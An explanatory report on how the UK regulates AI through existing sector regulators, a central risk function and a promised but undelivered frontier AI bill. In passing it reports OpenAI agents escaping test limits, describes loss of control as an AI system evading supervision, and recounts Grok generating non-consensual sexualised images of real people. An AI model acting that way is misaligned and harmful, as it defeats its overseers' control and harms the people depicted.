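# The UK's approach to AI regulation: sector regulators, a central risk function and the delayed frontier AI bill

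## What does the UK have instead of an AI law?

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It regulates AI mostly through laws that Parliament wrote for other purposes, such as data protection, equality, consumer rights and product safety, and through the public bodies that already enforce them. Governments have added a team in central government, the central risk function, which looks for AI risks that no single regulator covers. They have also added the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tested the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, since 2023 but has no legal power to demand access to them. Since July 2024 governments have promised a law for frontier developers, the few companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but they have not yet put a bill before Parliament.

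### How a rule becomes binding

British rules on AI range from laws that courts enforce to promises that companies can drop at any time. An Act of Parliament has the most force. A bill becomes an Act once the elected Commons and the unelected Lords have agreed the same text and the monarch has given formal assent. Acts often let ministers fill in the detail through secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually reject but not amend. Secondary legislation is as binding as the Act, as long as it stays within the powers the Act gave. It is also much quicker to make. Most bills take many months, while an order on new ministerial posts, the UK government's *The Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), dates from 4 April 2023, went before Parliament on 13 April and came into force on 3 May.

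Guidance is weaker. A regulator or minister uses it to explain how they interpret the law and what they expect of companies. Ignoring it is not usually an offence, but a company that does so may struggle to show that it obeyed the law itself.

AISI's work depends on voluntary commitments, which have no legal force. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the government had spent weeks in talks with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release (Narayan, 2026). The government would have had less need to negotiate if an Act had given AISI a legal right to that access.

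Much of the debate about AI law takes place through parliamentary procedures that do not make law, such as the King's Speech. The government writes the speech, and the monarch reads it out to open each session of Parliament. It lists the bills that ministers plan, but they are not obliged to follow through. In the speech of July 2024, the new Labour government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Deniston, Edwards and Bond noted the same day, in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, that the speech named no AI bill.

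A select committee is a cross-party group of members that examines a department's spending, administration and policy. It takes evidence, questions ministers and publishes recommendations, which the government must answer but need not accept. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety and security, in November. A private member's bill comes from an MP or peer who is not a minister. It goes through the same stages as a government bill, but few complete them because their sponsors don't control the timetable as the government does. Members often introduce one mainly to put pressure on ministers.

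### The 2023 white paper

The present arrangement dates from 29 March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented a white paper to Parliament. A white paper sets out what a government intends to do. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) asked existing regulators to take a common approach to using the powers they already had. It created no new offences or rights.

The main choice was to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Ministers declined to label whole sectors or techniques as high-risk. They pointed out that software for spotting superficial scratches on machinery is fairly harmless, even in critical infrastructure. They also said a chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothes shop does not need the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Ministers wanted regulators to consider what would be lost by not using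 AI, too, such as when it could make heavy industry safer.

This choice meant that the government did not have to define AI in law. Instead, it described AI by two traits. "Adaptivity" means that a system learns patterns from data and may draw inferences its programmers did not foresee. "Autonomy" means that some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control. Regulators could then write definitions to suit their own fields. The loose description did little harm while no legal duty depended on it, but a law for frontier models would need a more precise definition so that companies could tell whether it applied to them.

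Ministers also ruled out a new AI regulator, on the ground that it would confuse and probably conflict with the work of the existing ones. What they gave the existing ones was a set of five principles, which build on those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries:

- Safety, security and robustness: an AI system should work reliably and securely throughout its life, while the people responsible keep identifying and managing its risks.
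- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation uses AI, and to understand how the system reaches decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
- Fairness: a system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: there should be effective oversight of a system, and it should be clear who answers for it at each stage of its supply and use.
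- Contestability and redress: people whom an AI decision harms, or puts at real risk of harm, should be able to challenge it.

The principles were non-statutory, meaning that no Act required anyone to follow them. The fifth, for example, covered contestability and redress, but the UK government stated that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system could therefore do no more about it after March 2023 than before.

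Ministers expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles when Parliament had time, unless monitoring showed that regulators were managing without it. A regulator would have had to show that it had considered each principle, but could then have decided to do nothing. The duty would still have made a real difference to some regulators, which had told the government that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles at all. More than three years later, no government had adopted any additional statutory regime, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

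The plan divided the work among many regulators, so the white paper also gave central government support functions that covered the whole framework. The government would monitor whether the framework worked, assess risks across the economy, scan for new developments, help regulators apply the principles consistently, guide businesses and the public, and keep British rules compatible with foreign ones.

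Ministers decided against an AI Act because they thought rigid requirements would hold back businesses and slow the state's response as the technology changed. They expected small companies to suffer most, and the great majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. They also argued that regulators knew their own sectors better than anyone drafting a general law could. They considered the evidence thin, and cited a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser until that year, who had warned that rushed attempts to regulate AI would risk stifling innovation. They saw little harm in waiting, because Parliament could "reliably" bring in targeted measures once a need appeared.

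Some of these reasons have held up better than others. Sector expertise is still a good reason wherever a sector regulator exists. The worry about burdens could always be used to argue for new rules too, because industry had also complained to the same ministers that the patchwork of existing laws, with no cross-cutting rules, was creating uncertainty. The confidence that Parliament could act promptly now looks weakest, after more than two years of promises about frontier models and no bill.

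### Harm from uses and risk from models

The term "AI regulation" covers two different problems, and much of the British debate makes more sense when they are considered separately.

One risk the white paper describes is that a lender's AI tool, having learned from biased data, offers worse terms to applicants of one race or sex. The Equality Act 2010 forbids such discriminatory outcomes, data protection law requires fair handling of personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises lenders. Any of these may fall short in a particular case, but a company chose to use the tool for a purpose, a law governs that purpose, and a regulator is responsible for enforcing the law.

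The other problem starts with the model itself, sometimes before any customer has used it. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked about several OpenAI agents that escaped the limits set for a test in July 2026. (An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions itself, with little human supervision.) No bank or hospital was using those agents, so sector regulators had no "use" to investigate. The committee said the difference arises because a conventional tool performs a specific task, while a frontier model can serve many purposes.

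Sunak's ministers saw this difficulty in 2023. The UK government wrote that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator", and that a defect in one model could spread quickly to every product other companies had built on it. Ministers still thought it premature to act. They worried that giving too much responsibility to the developers of such models would hamper innovation, so they settled for close monitoring. They suggested that a legal duty to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power might come later. Deniston and colleagues recount that in its 2024 response to the consultation on the white paper, the same government said it would consider binding measures on the most capable general-purpose systems in certain circumstances, but had no plans to introduce them soon.

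Some existing law applies to how frontier developers build models, as well as to how people use them. Data protection law, for example, covers personal data that a developer uses in training. But no regulator has the job of judging whether a model is safe enough to train or release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed several gaps, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of a power to stop a developer.

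Ministers and their critics sometimes talk past each other on this point. In May 2026 an MP told Narayan that voluntary commitments through AISI were not enough and asked for enforceable standards. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026), Narayan first cited the regulations that apply to AI "at the point of use". He then cited new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 that let ministers bring unregulated chatbots under requirements on illegal content, and praised AISI's policy work. These regulations and powers apply to particular uses and services, but the MP had asked about the models.

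### Who is responsible now

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for AI policy from 2023. Penketh, in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, describes its original remit as economic growth and making the UK a science and technology superpower. Andy Burnham abolished it soon after he became prime minister in July 2026. A written statement on 21 July announced the changes, which were to take effect that day "where possible" (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). *Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet published the next day, confirms that DSIT's functions were to go to other departments. The Department for Business and Trade became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), and the culture department regained "digital" in its title.

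Narayan works across two of the departments that now share the field. According to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, his official profile, he became Minister of State for AI on 20 July 2026, jointly in the Cabinet Office and BIST, after ten months as a junior minister at DSIT. The profile and the fact sheet together give this division of work:

| Department | Main AI and digital responsibilities |
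|---|---|
| Cabinet Office | AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, AISI, the AI Economics Institute (with the Treasury), AI in the public sector |
| BIST | AI policy, data infrastructure, AI Growth Zones, research computing, semiconductors, Sovereign AI, AI adoption across the economy |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Online safety, misinformation and disinformation, telecoms, the Government Digital Service |

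Narayan's portfolio is split between BIST and the Cabinet Office, and neither half lists AI regulation. The closest entry is "AI policy", at BIST. However, the institute that knows most about frontier models is in the Cabinet Office, which also issued his October statement on AI risk. The official division of responsibilities does not make it obvious which department would take a frontier AI bill through Parliament.

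Patrick Vallance, now Lord Vallance, chairs the new AI Taskforce. In 2023 the government cited his review to argue against early regulation. He reports directly to the prime minister, while the taskforce reports to Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. That announcement, on 24 July, gave the taskforce the job of transforming public services and promoting economic growth. By October Narayan was also describing it as the lead on resilience to AI's risks.

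The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the break-up of DSIT. It argued that the department had only just recovered from its last reorganisation, and predicted that moving responsibilities again would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus. An argument in favour of the change is that AI now has a minister who attends Cabinet and AISI sits close to the prime minister.

Since the summer, the government's language has changed more than its policy. In September 2026 a spokesperson told Business Quarter that "we should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" as AI becomes more capable. The spokesperson added that any new measures would be based on evidence and address identified risks, which is close to the test that Sunak's ministers set in 2023. The government did not introduce a bill. In October Narayan told Parliament that the country could not rely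 solely on developers to assess and manage the risks of their products.

Burnham went further on 30 November, when he warned a parliamentary committee that AI could outpace human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) lists four principles that Burnham has proposed: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. They are separate from the five principles of 2023 and, like them, have no legal force. Burnham has not committed to new legislation.

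## How do existing regulators apply their powers to AI?

Seven regulators deal with most of the harm that AI can do to people in Britain. Each applies the laws it already enforces to AI, so what a regulator can do depends on whom those laws cover. They usually cover the organisation using an AI system, and only sometimes the company that built it.

| Regulator | Main laws it applies to AI | Maximum penalty |
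|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | UK GDPR, Data Protection Act 2018 | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | No fixed limit |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Competition Act 1998; Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | 10% of worldwide turnover |
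| Ofcom | Online Safety Act 2023 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Unlimited fine and prison, on conviction |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) | Equality Acts 2006 and 2010 | Cannot fine |
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE) | Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Unlimited fine and prison, on conviction |

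### What each regulator has done about AI

The ICO has the widest reach, because most AI systems that affect individuals use personal data. It can demand documents, inspect a company, order it to stop using data and fine it. The rules it enforces on automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026, when part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. Until then, a company could make a significant decision about someone entirely by computer only if a contract made it necessary, a law authorised it, or the person had explicitly consented. Now a company can do so on almost any lawful ground, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and have a human review it if they ask. A decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, which includes decisions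 that a clerk approves without reading.

The new rules make automated decisions easier to introduce, with more of the protection applying only after a decision is made. This works better for people who notice a bad decision and have time to challenge it than for people who never learn that a computer turned them down.

Enforcement can be slow. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI £7.5 million. The American company had collected photographs of faces from the internet to build a recognition system. Clearview argued that British law did not apply to it. A higher tribunal did not reject that argument until October 2025, and it sent the rest of the case back to a lower tribunal.

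The FCA supervises companies' conduct about as broadly as any British regulator. Its Consumer Duty requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and its rules for senior managers make named individuals answerable for parts of the business. According to Braidwood (2026), its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in December 2025 that the FCA planned no rules specific to AI because the technology changes "every three to six months". Instead, the FCA has offered firms places to experiment and more explanation of its existing rules. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers keep all their regulatory obligations when the firm uses AI agents.

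The CMA enforces competition and consumer law. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies for misleading consumers without going to court first. A false claim by a company's chatbot can be as unlawful as one in an advertisement. The CMA can also set rules for firms with "strategic market status", meaning entrenched power in a digital market. In October 2025 it gave Google that status in general search. The designation covered the AI-written summaries above search results but not Gemini, Google's chatbot. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their articles out of the summaries. These powers allow the CMA to act against a frontier developer over its market power, but not over the safety of its models.

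SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes a Competition Reform Bill that would limit the CMA's market reviews, which can now take more than three years, to between 18 and 24 months.

Ofcom regulates online services where users share content with each other, as well as search engines and pornography sites. A chatbot falls under its powers if it provides one of these services, but one that only talks privately to a single user may not. In November 2025 Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the operator of a "nudification" site, £50,000 for not having age checks. The fine did not cover the site's business of making fake nudes of people without their consent.

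The MHRA regulates software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis. Its rules apply to whoever builds the product, so a company that adapts a general model to read X-rays must show that the result is safe. The developer of the underlying model has no duties to the MHRA as long as it makes no medical claims. Since 2024 the agency has run a trial programme, the AI Airlock, to work out with manufacturers how to test devices whose behaviour may change after approval. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

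The two remaining bodies, the EHRC and the HSE, have done less that is specific to AI. The EHRC can investigate an organisation, issue a notice that it has broken equality law, go to court, or pay for another person's case. It supported Pa Edrissa Manjang, an Uber Eats courier who said that the company's facial recognition checks had locked him out of his job because he was black. Uber Eats settled in 2024. In August 2025 the EHRC won permission to intervene in a court case about the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. The HSE expects employers to assess the risks of AI that could injure someone, just as they would for other equipment. If a warehouse robot crushes a worker, the employer can be prosecuted under existing law.

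### How ministers steer the regulators

These regulators are independent to varying degrees, and ministers cannot tell them how to decide a case. In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's government asked the main ones to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and most did. The plans set out which existing powers each regulator thought it could use and what it meant to do next. The request had no legal force. The five principles had none either, because no government enacted the planned duty for regulators to have regard to them.

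The same government announced £10 million to improve regulators' skills and tools, which the Commons science committee found inadequate in May 2024. Split between a dozen or so bodies, it comes to well under £1 million each, enough only for a small team for a few years at public sector pay.

The regulators started with very different resources. Ofcom said in its 2024 plan that it had more than 100 technology specialists, about 60 of them in AI. The EHRC, which covers discrimination by every employer, lender and public body in Britain, had been on the same £17.1 million annual budget since 2016, and told ministers that this limited what it could do about AI. These figures are more than two years old, but the contrast matters because any AI system may discriminate, while relatively few fall under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces.

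Four of the seven regulators also work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom founded in 2020 and the FCA joined a year later. The forum has no powers of its own, but its members share research and try to avoid giving companies contradictory instructions. In 2024 they opened a pilot advice service for businesses whose questions involved more than one member. The other three regulators, the EHRC, the MHRA and the HSE, are not members.

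Since 2024 ministers have pushed regulators harder on growth than on AI risk. In December 2024 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, and two colleagues asked the main regulators for ideas to help the economy grow. A month later the government replaced the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. Parliament has also given financial regulators a secondary legal objective to support growth and competitiveness, but has not told them to consider the principle that AI systems should be fair.

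### A biased loan model

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide applications for personal loans. It bought the system from a software supplier, which built it on a frontier developer's model. After a year, someone discovers that the system rejects applicants from one ethnic group much more often than other people who are just as likely to repay. It had learned to mark people down for things that correlate with ethnicity, such as where they live, although nobody instructed it to consider ethnicity.

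An applicant refused a loan by a bank's AI system can sue the bank under the Equality Act 2010 for indirect discrimination, which means applying the same rule to everybody when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The bank has no defence in having meant no harm or having bought the system from someone else. It would have to show that using the system was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, which would be hard if a fairer system predicted repayment equally well. The applicant's main difficulty is proving the pattern in the first place, because she needs figures on other applicants and knows only that the bank refused her. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) could fund her claim, or investigate the bank and order it to draw up a plan to stop discriminating.

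The ICO could act against the bank if it had used her data unfairly, had not told her about the automated decision, or had refused her a human review. The FCA probably has the most effective powers here. It could use the Consumer Duty to make the bank change or withdraw the system and compensate everyone affected, whether or not they had complained. It could then fine the bank and discipline the senior manager responsible.

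The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, has had principles on managing the risk of faulty models since 2023. It would be concerned mainly with whether a bank understood its own lending, and less with whether a particular customer was treated fairly.

None of these regulators has a good way to act against the frontier developer. The FCA authorises firms that lend, but a developer does not need its permission to sell software. The Equality Act applies to the lender. It can also apply to a company that knowingly helps another to discriminate, but not to a developer that is unaware of the bank's lending system. The ICO could examine how the developer used personal data to train its model, but a successful case about training data would not get any applicant a loan.

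Since 2025 the Treasury has been able to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee that supplier directly. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered cloud computing subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated companies.

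Designation would not help the rejected applicant in any case. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties*, regulators can gather information from designated suppliers and assess how well their most important services would withstand disruption. They do not oversee the rest of the supplier's business, and banks remain responsible for the risks of whatever they buy. Regulators could demand improvements from Google if a failure of its cloud disrupted many banks, but if a bank ran a biased model on that cloud, they would take it up with the bank.

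There is a reasonable case for regulating only the bank and not the developer of its AI system. The bank chose to use the system for lending, has the applicants' records, and can switch the system off. The developer may know nothing about British borrowers. But this only works if banks can examine what they buy, and many find that hard. In a Bank of England and FCA survey published in November 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and a third of all uses came from outside suppliers. The FCA spoke to about 140 firms during 2025 and found that judging whether suppliers' AI fitted the firms' own risk limits was a "challenge", according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026).

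In its response to the regulator, *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry lobby group TheCityUK also asks how the rules apply when unregulated technology companies are part of the supply chain. Some of its members wanted worked examples, while others would accept further explanation only for problems that had been shown to exist.

The FCA may change which activities it regulates. In July 2026 it published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. The review predicts that AI systems will give advice, start transactions and carry out financial decisions within limits that people have agreed. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* says that the FCA will reconsider which activities need its permission within three to six months, so by early January 2027,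 but will leave the Consumer Duty and the rules for senior managers as they are. Wider regulation would most likely cover companies whose AI gives financial advice or moves money, because those activities resemble finance. It seems less likely to cover a company that only trained the model.

### Ofcom and Grok

The best-known test of the existing powers began at the end of 2025, when users of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results. AI Forensics, a research group, examined images connected with 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, it found that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. Some of the images users reported were of children.

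Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) sets out the duties in question. X had to assess the risk that its users would encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent this, and remove illegal content quickly once it knew about it. It also had to keep pornography away from children. On 15 January, X said that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026) welcomed this but kept the case open.

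The legal process has been much slower. Ofcom spent months using its powers to collect evidence. It discovered that, in certain circumstances, accounts without age checks could still open pornography that X was supposed to restrict, and X fixed the fault. On 14 October Ofcom paused the questions about children to make faster progress on illegal content. At the start of December, almost 11 months after it began, it had still made no finding. If it believes X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and let X reply before imposing a fine. In the most serious cases of continuing breach, it can also ask a court to order payment companies, advertisers or internet providers to stop serving a site, including on an interim basis.

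X changed its product twice without a ruling against it. The threat of a large fine may partly explain this, though X also faced public anger and pressure from other governments. The delay is more worrying as a precedent, because a company that did not care about its reputation could have kept producing the images while Ofcom collected evidence, unless Ofcom had persuaded a court to step in.

The case also exposed a gap in the law. Ofcom was investigating X, where people shared the pictures, and not xAI, the Musk company that built Grok. In February it said it could not investigate illegal images made with the separate Grok app because of how the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. Data protection law applies to anyone who processes photographs of identifiable people, so the ICO was able to cover xAI as well as X in its own investigation, which CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* mentions.

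Parliament has since changed the law, partly in response. In 2025 it had criminalised creating intimate images of an adult without consent, but ministers had not yet brought the offence into force. On the day Ofcom opened its case, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to bring it into force and make it a "priority offence" under the Online Safety Act. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, made it a priority offence. Platforms must now try to stop such images from appearing, as well as take them down, as Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains. In September Ofcom (2026) told platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce protections against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

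The same Act contains the power that Narayan cited in May, to bring chatbots under rules on illegal content. This power could close the gap that Ofcom found, but only if ministers use it. By 31 December 2026, they must either put draft regulations before Parliament or report on their progress towards using the power.

Two other offences in the Act are unusual in British law because they apply to people who make AI tools. One covers tools made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse, including models further trained for that purpose. The other covers making or supplying something for use as a generator of fake intimate images. Companies can commit both. The government had already been planning a ban on "nudification" tools, separately from Ofcom's case. Burton's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* reports doubts about whether the ban would cover a tool like Grok, which has many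 uses. The wording of the second offence leaves room for the same doubt, because a developer whose model can make almost any picture will say that it did not supply the model for generating fake intimate images.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism

Parliament has scrutinised regulators' handling of AI most closely in finance. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, assessed whether the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA were doing enough about the risks. The MPs concluded that the three were taking a "wait and see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. They recommended that, by the end of 2026, the FCA publish practical guidance and the Treasury designate the main AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. They also called for stress tests that simulate a market shock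 involving AI.

The three replied in April (Treasury Committee, *AI in financial services*, 2026). All of them rejected the "wait and see" label (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, 2026), arguing that existing rules already covered AI and that they were supervising firms in proportion to the risk. *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) gives the details. The PRA had made AI one of its supervisory priorities for 2026. The Bank was working with foreign authorities to simulate AI agents trading in financial markets, to learn when they might all sell at once and worsen a crisis. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

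The regulators did produce guidance. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and its trials with firms. According to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), it covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Firms had liked the promise of no special AI rules but had found it difficult to tell what the general rules meant in new situations. Defenders of the British approach tend to leave out this drawback, which can leave firms paying lawyers for years to guess how the existing rules apply while a regulator avoids writing new ones.

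The Treasury also partly met the committee's designation deadline. It named the big cloud providers and several financial technology suppliers, but no company whose main business is developing frontier models. Banks can buy such models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the designations may cover the services that supply many of the models banks use, but they don't cover how the models themselves behave. If many banks used the same flawed model, a regulator supervising them one at a time might not notice the pattern. The central risk function is responsible for looking for risks of that kind across the whole economy.

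The FCA's supervision has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, and lawyers expect it to step up supervision and enforcement. The findings undermine the claim in April that the existing framework was working, since the rules applied to all those firms and many were not following them properly. They also arguably count in the regulators' favour, because the FCA looked for problems and found them.

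### Sandboxes and the Regulating for Growth Bill

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it widely. British regulators already run several. The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data and computing power for experiments with AI. Its AI Live Testing scheme helps firms that are ready to use a system on real customers, but it is small, with two planned groups of about five to ten firms each. Companies in these schemes get advice, and the FCA can sometimes waive its own rules, but it cannot suspend an Act of Parliament.

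The Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the King's Speech of May 2026, would put sandboxes on a statutory footing across the economy. It would allow existing rules to be relaxed temporarily so that businesses could test AI and other new technology in real conditions. Bacudo (2026) reports in *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* that departments would also gain powers to revise or repeal regulations they consider outdated or burdensome. The speech included no bill to regulate AI itself.

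Some rules hinder the use of AI for no good reason. A law that requires a human signature, for example, may have been written before anyone expected a machine to do the job, and a supervised trial is a sensible way to find out whether the signature still protects anyone. A trial can also produce the evidence that ministers have said since 2023 they need before they make new rules.

*UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the objection that companies would be testing AI on the public with fewer safeguards. Industry groups liked the idea but complained that businesses still lacked clarity about the wider rules. The danger to the public depends on which protections ministers can relax. In October 2025, the government consulted on a similar scheme, the AI Growth Lab, and suggested that some might be off limits, including consumer protection, workers' rights and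 fundamental rights. The danger is modest if the final Act contains a list like that. But if the Act leaves the choice to ministers, a bank could ask to test a lending system without offering human reviews, and the applicants who lost that right would probably not know they were part of a trial.

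## What does the central risk function do?

The model behind the bank's biased loan decisions could also be used in a recruitment tool and a council's housing system. The FCA might notice the biased loans, and the EHRC might notice a few of the cases involving job applicants or tenants, but no regulator is responsible for connecting the cases.

No sector regulator is responsible for what a general-purpose model could teach an amateur about making a pathogen. In its 2023 white paper, the UK government listed AI biosecurity among the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team should monitor.

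Ministers also needed a way to compare risks. They had chosen to tolerate some risk from AI rather than intervene every time, which only makes sense if someone can judge which risks are tolerable. The FCA can rank the risks facing borrowers, but it can't weigh them against a small chance of a pandemic.

### What ministers promised and what they built

The central functions in the white paper covered much more than monitoring risks. The table shows the progress ministers had made on them by April 2024. It draws on a UK government progress report from February 2024 and on Donelan (2024), a reply to a House of Lords committee from Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary.

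| Function promised in 2023 | Progress by April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Assessing risks across the economy | Recruited a team in DSIT and started a risk register |
| Scanning for new developments | Gave the risk team and AISI parts of this work |
| Helping regulators apply the principles consistently | Published first guidance; promised a steering committee of officials and regulators |
| Supporting innovators | Funded the pilot advice service run by four regulators |
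| Educating businesses and the public | Backed a hub for technical standards; promised a guide to checking AI systems |
| Keeping rules compatible with foreign ones | Signed agreements on AI with five countries |
| Monitoring whether the framework works | Still drafting a plan |

The steering committee did not satisfy MPs on the Commons science committee, who in 2024 thought dividing responsibility for general-purpose AI among so many regulators was bound to cause confusion. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the MPs wanted a much more developed and powerful centre.

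The slow start on monitoring probably mattered more. Ministers had intended to measure whether the framework was reducing unacceptable risks and whether regulators were holding back innovation without good reason, but in February 2024 they had not yet consulted on what to measure. Governments have said ever since that they will legislate when the evidence supports it, and this function would have collected much of that evidence.

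### The risk team and its register

DSIT set up the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) in autumn 2023, at about the same time as AISI. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute would give CAIRF up-to-date information on frontier AI. AISI was to test the models, while CAIRF considered every kind of AI, the weaknesses in society that could make harm worse, and the downstream effects on people.

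Donelan told the Lords that the team included policy officials, lawyers, economists, data scientists and machine learning engineers. She did not say how many people were on the team, but she said that AISI had taken on 30 technical experts.

The team's main product is the AI Risk Register, a list of individual risks that AI poses to the country, including both immediate problems, such as bias, and possible catastrophes. Ministers have described the process only in outline. Saqib Bhatti, then a technology minister, explained in February 2024 that CAIRF identifies a risk, assesses it, finds a part of government to own it, and then monitors it. The owner is supposed to act on the risk. The Home Office, for example, was responsible for AI's effects on fraud, terrorism and child sexual abuse, while DSIT kept the risks that cut across departments. If a serious risk fell outside every regulator's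 remit, the team would suggest a remedy, such as widening one regulator's remit.

Departments can also report risks to the team. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) encourages officials who build or buy AI systems to keep a log of AI risks and share it with CAIRF. The team could then see which problems recur and work out their common causes.

The government does not appear to have published the register, so outsiders cannot check how well any of this works. They cannot see what the entries say, how the team scores them, which departments are responsible for them or whether any of the risks have fallen. In early 2024 an MP asked how many risks were on the register. The minister's reply, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, gave no number but said that publication would start that spring. In December, after the change of government, Lord Vallance, then a science minister,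 said only that ministers were "considering how best to engage the wider public".

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI could help someone attack a power station would be useful to an attacker. The case for keeping an entry on biased lending secret seems weaker. In other fields, the government already keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a less sensitive version, the National Risk Register, so that councils, companies and emergency services can prepare.

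CAIRF worked with the Cabinet Office to keep its own register consistent with the classified assessment. The public assessment contains much less about AI. An MP asked whether the next public edition would include a scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency, and that the government keeps all the risks under review.

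### Loss of control as an example

The government has not published an entry from the register, so nobody outside government can follow a real risk through it from start to finish. The closest available example is loss of control, which Jarvis confirmed is in the AI register. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operator's oversight or instructions. According to the House of Lords Library, this could happen because people stop supervising a system properly when its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, or because the system actively evades supervision.

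CAIRF then has to assess how likely the risk is and how bad it would be. Its method is not public, but the toolkit shows how the government wants departments to score the risks of their own AI projects. Officials give each risk a likelihood from 1 (less than a 5% chance) to 5 (more than 80%) and an impact from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiply the two scores.

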